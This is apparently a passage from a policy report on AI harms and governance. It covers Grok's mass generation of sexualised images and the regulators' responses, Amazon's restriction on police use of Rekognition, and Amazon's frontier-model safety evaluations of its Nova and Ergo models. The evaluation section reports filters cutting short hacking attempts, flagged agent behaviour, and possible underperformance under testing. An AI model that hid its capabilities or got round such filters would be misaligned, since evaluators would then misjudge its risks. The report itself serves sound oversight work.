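The earliest widely quoted estimate of scale came from Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes and social media. She examined everything Grok's account posted over 24 hours in early January and found that it posted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or showed someone undressed, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported. Her estimate covers only one day, so it is weak evidence of the rate on other days.

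Conger and colleagues covered a longer period. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images of women, the other classified those as sexual or not, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women, and describe that figure as conservative. Applied to the 4.4 million images, that share gives at least 1.8 million.

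The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from that period, and its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. It then applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made in that time (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the figures). Its total is higher partly because it counted men and children as well as women. It also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

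Averaged over the days they cover, the Times estimate is about 8,300 images an hour and the center's is about 11,400, so all three estimates are within a factor of two of each other. That is good agreement for methods with such different definitions. None of them measures how many of the people depicted had objected or how many images broke a law, and some of the pictures were of users who had asked for them.

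The estimate for children is less certain. The center found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample, and each sampled image represents about 230 on X, which gives a total of roughly 23,000. Another random sample could easily have contained 85 or 120 such images, so sampling error alone could put the total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Errors in judging age from a picture would add to the uncertainty. Even 19,000 is a very large number for material of this kind. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, reported that 2% of the images it analysed showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes images that were not sexualised.

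Musk had sued the center in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending when the Grok estimates came out. The center is therefore not a neutral party, but the Times used its own method and reached a figure of the same order of magnitude.

### What the companies said and did

On 1 January an xAI employee replied to a complaint on X that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. The next day Grok's account posted a message about "lapses in safeguards", but the chatbot had generated that text in reply to users, so it is not evidence of the company's view. X's first official response came on 3 January, when its Safety account said that X removes illegal content, permanently suspends the accounts responsible and works with the police. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that the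 statement blamed users and announced no change to Grok. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) Musk likewise wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

Musk later said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This does not contradict the center's estimate, which included children in underwear or swimwear. He also said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that when "adversarial hacking" of its prompts leads to something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". That is hard to reconcile with reports that Grok had been fulfilling such requests since the spring. xAI answered CNN's questions with an automatic email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

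X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), and the number of images fell sharply. Critics replied that the company was charging for the abuse. On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The ban applied to all users, and X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

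The changes did not at first cover Grok's separate app and website. xAI promised to block such images in the app wherever they are illegal, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make them with the app. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the center's sample were still publicly visible on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*.

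The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), published in October, cites Reuters findings that Grok was still sexualising pictures of people even when users said the people pictured had not consented. The article does not date the tests, so they are weak evidence of how Grok behaved that autumn, but they suggest that the January restrictions were incomplete.

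The scandal also brought in users. Average daily downloads of Grok's app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December. X's head of product announced record engagement on the platform without mentioning the images. xAI did later start hiring for its safety team, including for a post to build models that detect abuse.

### What European and British law require

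The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, puts its heaviest duties on very large platforms such as X. They must regularly identify and assess the serious risks their services create, and take measures to reduce them. These "systemic" risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Before launching a feature that would critically change its risks, a platform must also assess that feature separately and send the report to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

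For Grok's image editor, this would have meant asking in advance what would happen when anyone could have a stranger's photograph altered in public, and limiting the tool accordingly. X's safety staff had reportedly already told management much of the answer. The law requires the company to assess and mitigate risks and report on them, but the company can still decide to launch without waiting for permission.

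X had published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and none of them mentioned Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, adds that one report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X had no right to leave it out of the reports. If the Commission disagreed, any platform could avoid reporting on its riskiest features by having a sister company run them.

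Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users can encounter each other's posts, and it focuses on illegal content and content that harms children. Services must assess the risks of both, take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing the most serious illegal material, including intimate images shared without consent, and remove such material quickly once they know of it. Like the EU's law, the Act applies to what a company does before a launch, and Ofcom, the regulator, is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes (SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026)). But Ofcom's outline of the duties in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) does not include a requirement to send the regulator a report before a launch.

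Under the British law, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw or internet providers block the site. The law also affects staffing, because Ofcom's codes of practice list adequately resourced and trained moderation teams among the measures that help a service comply.

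The Act's main weakness in this case is that it covers the platform but not the maker of the model. Ofcom decided on 3 February 2026 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, offers search, or produces pornography. Ofcom can therefore question X about the pictures on its site but has much less power over xAI, which decides what images Grok will generate. X's own safety staff likewise had much less influence over xAI than over the content on X.

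### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January 2026. It called X's restrictions that month a "welcome development" but continued investigating, and in February and March its researchers tested X and Grok using their own accounts. Ofcom found that some accounts without verified ages could still reach pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. After X corrected this, Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October to illegal content, including how X handles reports and complaints about such content. It set aside the duties to protect children from legal but harmful material without deciding whether X had broken them. Ofcom has made no finding about the Grok images. If it sees reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before a final decision.

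Six days after that update, Ofcom's chair told a parliamentary committee that X was a good early example of a company changing its behaviour (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). In May, X had promised Ofcom that it would review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster, and it met its first targets. Those promises were unrelated to Grok, and Ofcom was still worried about how well X dealt with such content.

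The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X had assessed and reduced Grok's risks and had submitted the required report before launch (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised", but more than ten months later it had not reached a decision. In late 2025 it had fined X €120 million for deceptive design, chiefly the blue check marks, in the first penalty under the Digital Services Act. X is asking an EU court to annul that fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Associated Press, 2026). A heavier penalty over Grok would probably meet the same opposition. California's attorney general and Britain's data protection regulator have also opened investigations,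 and India ordered X to review Grok's technology and governance.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps. Companies may not sell or use such systems in the EU, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban.

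Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that a general image generator can stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection. Whether a product like Grok can stay will depend almost entirely on what counts as adequate. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The ban fills the gap that Ofcom ran into, because it applies to suppliers of AI systems as well as the platforms where the pictures appear.

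Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. Early evidence on enforcement is not encouraging. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online on the day the ban began, and that most of the biggest could be reached from at least two EU countries. One day is too soon to judge a law, but the case against a general chatbot with some safeguards will be harder to prove than the case against these sites, which exist to do what the ban forbids.

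## Amazon's restriction on police use of face recognition

Amazon sells much of its AI to other organisations, which decide how to use it, so it depends more on use restrictions than X and xAI, which could have changed Grok themselves. Its best-known restriction concerns Rekognition, an image-analysis service from its cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Since June 2020 Amazon has barred police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations.

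### How a score becomes a match

Rekognition's facial analysis describes a single face, for example by estimating the person's gender or detecting a smile. Its face matching measures how alike two faces are. Amazon's restriction on police use covers only face matching.

To compare two faces, Rekognition finds the face in each picture, crops and straightens it, and converts it into a "face vector", a list of numbers that represents the face. It then compares the two vectors and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. A customer can compare one photograph with another, or search for one face in a collection the customer has supplied, such as a sheriff's arrest photographs. AWS points out that the customer, not Rekognition, decides whether two faces match. Customers often do this by choosing a threshold and treating every higher score as a match.

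Suppose a detective searches 25,000 arrest photographs for a match to a shop camera's picture of a thief. The three best matches are different men, with scores of 97, 91 and 83. A threshold of 80 returns all three, 95 returns one, and 99 returns none. If the man who scored 97 is the thief, a threshold of 99 misses him. But if the thief has never been arrested, all three men are innocent, and only the threshold of 99 keeps them all from becoming suspects. The detective can't tell from the scores which is the case.

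*About-Face*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that each face recognition system has its own scale, so a score is useful mainly for comparison with other scores from the same system. A score of 80, for example, does not mean an 80% chance that two pictures show the same person.

### The ACLU's test

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) built a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and used Amazon's Rekognition software to search it for every member of Congress. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reported that the software wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. The test cost $12.33 and used Rekognition's default confidence threshold of 80 percent.

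About 5% of the 535 members of Congress were falsely matched. Searching for 535 faces among 25,000 photographs takes about 13.4 million comparisons, and roughly two per million were wrong. Because each search makes 25,000 comparisons, even this low error rate gives an innocent person about a one in 20 chance of a match. In a database of a million photographs, the same rate would produce about two false matches per search.

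People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches. Roughly one in ten members of colour were falsely matched, compared with one in 25 other members. The numbers are small, but chance alone would produce a gap this wide in fewer than two out of 100 such tests.

Amazon objected to the test's confidence threshold. Matt Wood, who ran AI at AWS, wrote in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) that 80% suits general uses but is wrong for public safety, where AWS recommends 99%. He also said that the company had repeated the test at 99% with a much larger database of 850,000 faces and found no false matches. The ACLU replied that Amazon's advice had gone from a default of 80% to 95% and then 99% within 48 hours, according to GeekWire. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes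 both an AWS spokesperson, who gave 95% as the minimum for police, and Wood, who recommended 99% shortly afterward. An earlier post on Amazon's blog, published together with a police customer, had used 85%.

Wood was right that the threshold matters a lot, and the ACLU's result is weak evidence about a police force that uses 99. But Amazon counted only false matches in its repeat test. A threshold of 100 would also have produced almost none, but it would have missed most of the people the police were looking for. Because a higher threshold misses more suspects, some police will want a lower one.

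In January 2019 Gizmodo reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used no minimum confidence threshold. Its system, which Amazon had helped design, showed officers the five most similar faces, however low the scores. According to POGO's timeline, Amazon had again told police to use a 99 percent threshold only days before the report. Wood then defended the sheriff's office, saying that people investigated every lead, and an AWS spokesman said the police were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". Amazon later went back to recommending 99 percent. This episode is better evidence than either side's test because it shows what a real police customer did and that AWS treated its own threshold as optional.

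Accuracy has probably improved since then, but larger databases offset some of the gain. AWS has published results from iBeta, an outside testing laboratory, for six groups defined by skin tone and gender. With a threshold of 95 and sharp, well-lit photographs, the false match rate for the worst-performing group was about 1.2 per million comparisons. At that rate, a search of a million arrest photographs would still return about one wrong person. The rate could be higher for pictures from a shop's camera, which are rarely sharp or well lit.

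### The 2019 audit

*Actionable Auditing*, a January 2019 study by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto, tested how well facial analysis products from several companies, including Amazon's Rekognition, classified people's gender. Rekognition mistook 19% of women and 31% of darker-skinned women for men. Microsoft's product mistook 1.5% of darker-skinned women for men, according to VentureBeat.

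Wood responded in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He mainly argued that facial analysis and face matching use different technology and training data, so errors in one do not measure errors in the other. He added that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition and not disclosed their confidence threshold. AWS had itself tested more than 12,000 pictures, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy.

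Wood was right that the audit did not measure how often police would match the wrong person, and quoting the 31% as if it did is a mistake. POGO thought that a system that had trouble classifying a group's faces would probably also have trouble matching them, which is plausible, but the audit could not establish it. Wood was less convincing on gender classification itself, because his post gave no error rates. More than 70 AI researchers soon signed an open letter saying that Amazon had misrepresented the technical details of the audit and asking the company to stop selling Rekognition to police.

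*Saving Face* (2020), a follow-up, suggests that the criticism had an effect. In gender classification, the gap between the groups with the most and fewest errors had shrunk to half a percentage point at Amazon, compared with 19 points at Clarifai, a company the earlier audits did not cover. But Amazon and Microsoft still had large gaps on other tasks, and the researchers suspect that companies fix only what outsiders have publicly tested.

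### The moratorium

Campaigners had been asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police since May 2018, and in June civil rights leaders delivered 150,000 signatures to its headquarters. Amazon refused for two years. Police in Orlando, Florida, ended a trial of the software in June 2018 after criticism from civil liberties groups and some Amazon investors (Detrick (2018), in *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition*), but later started another.

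On 25 May 2020, a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police brutality spread across the United States. On 8 June, IBM's chief executive told Congress the company would stop selling face recognition. Two days later, Amazon announced "a one-year moratorium on police use" of its technology in a two-paragraph post. Amazon said Congress seemed ready to regulate face recognition and a year might give lawmakers enough time to do so.

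Amazon exempted organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims, such as Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics. Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police* noted that Marinus Analytics supplies anti-trafficking tools to law enforcement. Some police work could therefore still benefit from Rekognition through a supplier from the start of the restriction.

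The moratorium in AWS's terms was narrower than the one Amazon had announced. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of the terms for its article *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The copy from 24 June did not mention a moratorium. The terms included one from 26 June, but it applied only to police use "in connection with criminal investigations", a limit that was not in Amazon's announcement.

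In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021). It gave no reason for the extension. According to Common Dreams (2021), campaigners welcomed the extension but called for a federal ban, which a company could not withdraw.

AWS's service terms of 11 May 2026 still include the moratorium. It covers the "face comparison feature" when police departments use it in criminal investigations, but exempts searches for missing people. Police may use Rekognition's other features, such as finding weapons in pictures. AWS separately closed Rekognition's live video analysis to new customers on 30 April 2026, without linking the decision to policing. Recent users keep their access, and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes* points others to the still-image service for processing video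 frames.

### Why Amazon acted when it did

Amazon later presented the moratorium as one of several steps in a long effort to prevent misuse. In its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders, it wrote that it had extensively reviewed its legal terms in early 2020, in consultation with police customers and civil society groups. But the review led to conditions for police who used Rekognition, such as telling the public about it. Amazon would have had little reason to write those conditions if it had already planned to bar police from using the product. The review may have made managers more aware of the risks, but it doesn't explain why Amazon introduced a ban in June.

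Investors had objected since 2018 and Amazon had kept selling Rekognition, so shareholder pressure doesn't explain the timing of the moratorium. In 2022 the board still opposed a shareholder proposal about Rekognition, citing the moratorium as a reason shareholders did not need to support it. The proposals did not change the policy, but they did make Amazon describe its safeguards in a formal document, which is useful to outsiders.

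The protests and IBM's exit fit the timing much better. They made sales of face recognition to police a national issue within days, and Microsoft announced limits that same week. The earlier civil rights campaigns also contributed, because without the ACLU's test and the audit, fewer people would have known that Amazon sold such a product or that it might be less accurate for Black people. The Associated Press reported that Amazon's employees had also pressed it to stop.

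Amazon said it imposed the ban in the hope of legislation. That explains why the ban was to last a year, but it does not explain as well why Amazon had rejected a pause until that week, because the ACLU had been asking Congress for a moratorium since 2018. In September 2026, members of Congress revived a bill that would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems, according to Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*. The bill concerns federal agencies, while most American police departments are local. Amazon probably kept the ban in 2021 because Congress had not acted and because lifting it would have revived the campaign against the company.

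It is hard to judge how much Amazon gave up without figures for Rekognition's sales to police. In 2018 the ACLU asked Amazon to disclose every government agency that had bought the service. If few agencies had bought it, the moratorium was a way to end a damaging dispute with little lost revenue. It was still real restraint, because Amazon gave up a use it had promoted to police and defended in public for two years.

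### How Amazon enforces its rules

All Rekognition customers must follow AWS's acceptable use policy and its legal terms. Amazon promises to suspend or end the access of any customer it finds breaking them. Further duties apply when law enforcement agencies compare faces in criminal investigations:

- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on an identification that could affect someone's civil liberties.
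- The agency must train its staff to operate the system and interpret its results.
- It may not keep a particular person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a court order, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious harm.
- It must tell the public how it uses face recognition and what safeguards it has.

These duties are sensible, though they do not set a minimum threshold. It is less clear who they apply to. The terms define a law enforcement agency as a government body whose main purpose is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution, which plainly includes police departments. But the moratorium already bars police departments from comparing faces in most criminal investigations, so the duties matter mainly for agencies that Amazon does not count as police departments. The terms give an FBI statement as an example of good disclosure. The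 moratorium clause does not define "police department".

Expert review happens mostly before AWS sells anything. AWS describes design consultations and assessments by its responsible AI specialists, along with routine testing and reviews with customers. This work can make the software more accurate, but to check how each customer uses it, AWS depends largely on what customers disclose and on outside reports of abuse.

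Andy Jassy, then the head of AWS, said that the vast majority of police departments followed Amazon's guidance. When they did not, he said, "we have conversations", and AWS would cut off any it found using the service irresponsibly (CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*). Wood wrote in January 2019 that AWS suspends customers who infringe civil rights, but he gave no example. He also said that AWS had received no reports of police misuse in more than two years.

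The absence of reports is weak evidence that police have not misused the software. The people most likely to complain are those the police question because of a false match, and they may never learn that software was involved. The number of reports also depends on what counts as misuse. The sheriff's office in Oregon ignored the recommended threshold, and Amazon defended the office.

Outsiders can check part of this. Anyone can read the terms and compare them with old copies on web archives to find changes. Anyone with an AWS account can test the software's accuracy, as the ACLU did at little cost. Researchers can also look for the public disclosures that law enforcement customers must make, although each agency chooses their form and content. But outsiders can't see which police departments have accounts, whether any of them use the software to compare faces, or whom AWS has turned away.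 To find out, they would need Amazon's customer records, an audit with access to those records, or a leak.

### Later tests of the rule

In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed in its public list of AI projects that the FBI was using Rekognition in a programme called Project Tyr. The entry described customising the software to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in lawfully acquired images, and did not mention face recognition. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies and whether Amazon had blocked the FBI's access to the face features. Amazon replied that the moratorium concerned police departments and that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation. The disclosure does not show a breach, but Amazon's reply did not answer either question. The FBI declined to comment.

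Charles Forrest, a former employee who sued Amazon in Britain under a whistleblower law after it dismissed him, alleges that the company sold Rekognition to British police despite the moratorium. According to his documents, the Police National Database ran the software on millions of arrest photographs. Amazon denies breaching the moratorium, and Biometric Update had not verified the documents when it published *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. The documents are also weaker evidence because they sometimes equate any use of AWS with use of Rekognition, though an agency can store data with AWS without analysing faces.

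The rule also leaves out Ring, the Amazon company that makes doorbell cameras. Campaigners urged Ring to do the same when Amazon announced the moratorium, but the contract restricts only police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature. It does not cover homeowners whose doorbells recognise visitors. If a homeowner gives the police a clip and the visitor's name, the police get an identification made by face recognition without running a search themselves.

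The moratorium covers police use, so it also would not apply to military use. In November 2026 The Guardian, citing leaked documents and military sources, reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre early in the war in Gaza. The military reportedly used Rekognition to look for hostages and suspected militants (The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*). It would not comment on its contracts. The extra duties for law enforcement agencies probably would not apply to an army either, which would leave only the acceptable use policy to restrict such use.

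An AWS spokesperson told The Guardian that the company had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. That may reasonably protect customers' privacy, but it is hard to reconcile with Jassy's assurance that AWS knew how most police departments were using Rekognition. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, the leaked documents indicate that the military told Amazon in advance that it planned to use Rekognition for face recognition. If so, AWS could have reviewed the plan without looking at the customer's data.

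## Amazon's safety review of its own AI models

Amazon's restriction on police use of face recognition depends on how customers behave, which Amazon mostly can't see. It has far more control over the AI models it builds, such as the Nova family, which it sells through its Bedrock cloud service. Amazon chooses the training data, can test a model before anyone else uses it, and can decide not to release it.

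### Who does the work

Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company organises safety reviews of its own AI models. In it, Amazon answers an OECD questionnaire about a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in 2023.

Amazon divides responsible AI into eight dimensions: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. Controllability means having ways to monitor and steer a system. Veracity and robustness mean getting correct answers even when the input is strange or hostile.

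A central Responsible AI Governance team coordinates policy across the company. Responsible AI teams in different parts of Amazon write requirements for product teams, which Amazon calls "builder teams", and assess their progress "as implementation continues to advance", which suggests the checks don't yet reach every team. Some staff who work on Amazon's own models learned the job on its voice assistant, Alexa, according to the University of Washington's *Building trust into AI*.

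Amazon tests its Nova models throughout development, using public and private question sets and tasks that customers are likely to give them. People grade some of the answers. Red teaming is both manual and automated, and outside firms handle subjects that need specialist knowledge, such as chemical and biological weapons. When a test reveals a fault, developers can retrain the model or adjust the filters that screen each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user.

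Amazon does not store the prompts customers send to Bedrock or let staff review them, so after release it relies heavily on automated filters and outside reports to find misuse. A fault missed before release may therefore be hard to find later.

Amazon also publishes AI Service Cards for customers. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement for a summit in Britain, lists the four parts of each card: an overview of the service, its intended uses and limits, its design and test results, and advice on deploying it. In the card for Nova 2 Lite, AWS recommends that customers test the model on their own material for each use.

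In its answers on governance, Amazon does not name anyone who can stop a release, but a separate Amazon document assigns that decision for the most severe risks.

### The Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, following a commitment that it and other developers had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. A frontier safety framework names dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models and sets out what the company will do if a model reaches them. Amazon's has three "critical capability thresholds":

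- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.
- Offensive cyber operations: the model can enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value software vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
- Automated AI research: the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks, for example by speeding up work on weapons.

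The first two thresholds count only "material uplift", meaning help beyond what is already available from public research or tools such as internet search. Researchers can measure uplift with a controlled trial. Suppose 50 novices plan an attack using only a search engine, and 50 others also have the model. If experts judge three of the first group's plans workable, then four workable plans in the second group would mean the model made little difference, and 30 would mean it made a large one. The framework doesn't give a figure at which uplift becomes material, so Amazon has to judge the cases in between.

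The third threshold is very high. A model that did nine-tenths of the research would not "fully" automate it, but might still greatly speed up AI development.

Amazon tests its models during training, before release, and before any major update that could make them meaningfully more capable. The first test is a "maximal capability evaluation", which measures the most a model can do. If the model crosses a capability threshold, Amazon must add safeguards and test whether they work.

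These safeguards must include safety and security measures. Safety measures keep users from accessing the dangerous capability. For example, developers can remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, and filter requests and answers. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who stole them could run the model without Amazon's filters. Amazon promises not to deploy the model until the safeguards are adequate.

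The testing team must report any threshold crossing to the senior vice president responsible for the model's developers, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards, review the second round of tests and make a "go/no-go decision". Most companies publish less clear accounts of who has the final say. But all the decision-makers work for Amazon, and one of the first to hear of a problem is the executive whose staff built the model. That executive is now probably Peter DeSantis, whom *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) identifies as senior vice president for foundational AI models.

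Amazon's promise not to deploy covers only public release. A model that could automate AI research would be dangerous inside Amazon well before any customer could use it.

### How Amazon tested Nova Premier

Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, describe how Amazon applied the framework to what was then its most capable model. They work on responsible AI for Nova at Amazon. Many of the same staff later tested a newer model, Nova 2 Lite, as Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, report. Their scores allow a comparison of three models, starting with the older Nova Pro:

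| Automated test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Finding the error in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Correcting laboratory procedures in free text | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Solving hard problems in virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Hacking challenges without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
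| Hacking challenges with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Nova Premier scored only slightly higher than Nova Pro on knowledge of hazardous biology and chemistry, but much higher on practical laboratory problems. Its virology result is the most worrying, because expert virologists averaged only 22% on the virology test even with internet access. A novice with Nova Premier still might not be able to make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and manual skill.

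Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then gave Nova Premier 120 prompts about biology, and three experts scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the prompts outright and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats.

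This was not an uplift study of the kind the framework describes. Nobody attempted the same tasks without the model, so the results can't show how much help it adds beyond a search engine. The experts' prompts also left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Krishna and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory and promise more rigorous tests for later models.

To test Nova Premier on cyber operations, Amazon used 40 public hacking challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The model solved one without guidance, a score of 2.5%. Amazon's security staff also tried to get it to write malware that would evade detection and find security flaws in old, unpatched versions of open-source software. They concluded that the model met the safety requirements.

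These tests do not clearly show how capable the model was. A content filter stopped the model before it finished its attack in one challenge, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that safety training limited its performance in others. The framework calls for testing a model's maximum capability first and its safeguards separately. These results combine the two, so a user who bypassed the filters might have achieved more.

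The evidence on Nova Premier's ability to do AI research is better. Amazon gave it open-ended engineering tasks, such as repairing a language model with a corrupted component. On that task, Nova Premier worked out part of the damaged model's structure from error messages, then submitted a version that crashed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked Nova Premier's work on six tasks and found that every solution either failed or was much worse than the reference solution.

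Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked on a research task in scenarios created by an adversarial program. Other AI models flagged 32% of Nova Premier's agents for review, compared with 17% of Nova Pro's. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and decided that none of it crossed a threshold. METR agreed that Nova Premier had not reached the threshold for AI research. But it noticed that filters had been on during the simulations and recommended repeating some tests without them, in case the model had performed below its real ability.

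Krishna and colleagues concluded that Nova Premier was safe for public release. They were probably right about AI research, where the model was far below the threshold. The evidence for their conclusion about biological weapons is much weaker.

### Nova 2 Lite and Ergo

No Amazon model is publicly known to have crossed a threshold. Nova 2 Lite stayed below all three, but a more rigorous study by Nemesys, with nearly 800 participants, found that the model gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical side of planning radiological attacks. Amazon extended its filters and monitoring in response, although the framework did not require safeguards below the threshold. This is good evidence that the tests can change a product. However, Krishna and colleagues do not give the size of the uplift, so outsiders can't judge how close the model came to the threshold.

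Their report also describes the cyber threshold in two ways. One passage refers to enabling a "non-expert", while the framework and the report's conclusion refer to people with moderate skill. A model has to do more for a beginner than for someone who already knows the basics, so a test based on the first wording could pass a model that exceeds the framework's threshold.

Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, is harder to make safe because anyone can run it on their own hardware and retrain it on their own data. It is Amazon's first in-house model with downloadable weights and has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Amazon does not appear to have published an evaluation of Ergo under the framework. It may well have tested the model without yet reporting the results, since Ergo launched only a few days ago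 and the evaluation of Nova 2 Lite appeared eight weeks after that model's release. But nobody can recall downloaded weights if a later evaluation reveals problems. Amazon had called for rigorous testing of AI in September, according to the headline of Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

Most of the framework's safeguards don't work for a model with public weights, like Ergo. Users who run Ergo themselves can leave out Amazon's filters, and Amazon can't monitor their prompts or cut off their access. Security measures that keep the weights secret no longer apply. Amazon can still remove dangerous training data and try to make the model resist malicious retraining, but a determined user has unlimited time to overcome that resistance. Ergo's safety therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model is below the framework's thresholds.

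Ergo also writes code well, which makes the cyber threshold especially relevant. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 74% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each scored 71%. Both did much better than Ergo on Amazon's private software tasks. None of these scores measures hacking, but finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one.

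Amazon could argue that Ergo adds little risk because anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that scored 78% on DeepSWE. The framework counts only uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which could include a rival's model. The argument is reasonable for a single release, since Kimi would remain available even if Amazon withheld Ergo. But if every company used it, the permitted level of danger could rise with each new public model without any company crossing a threshold.

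### California's SB 53

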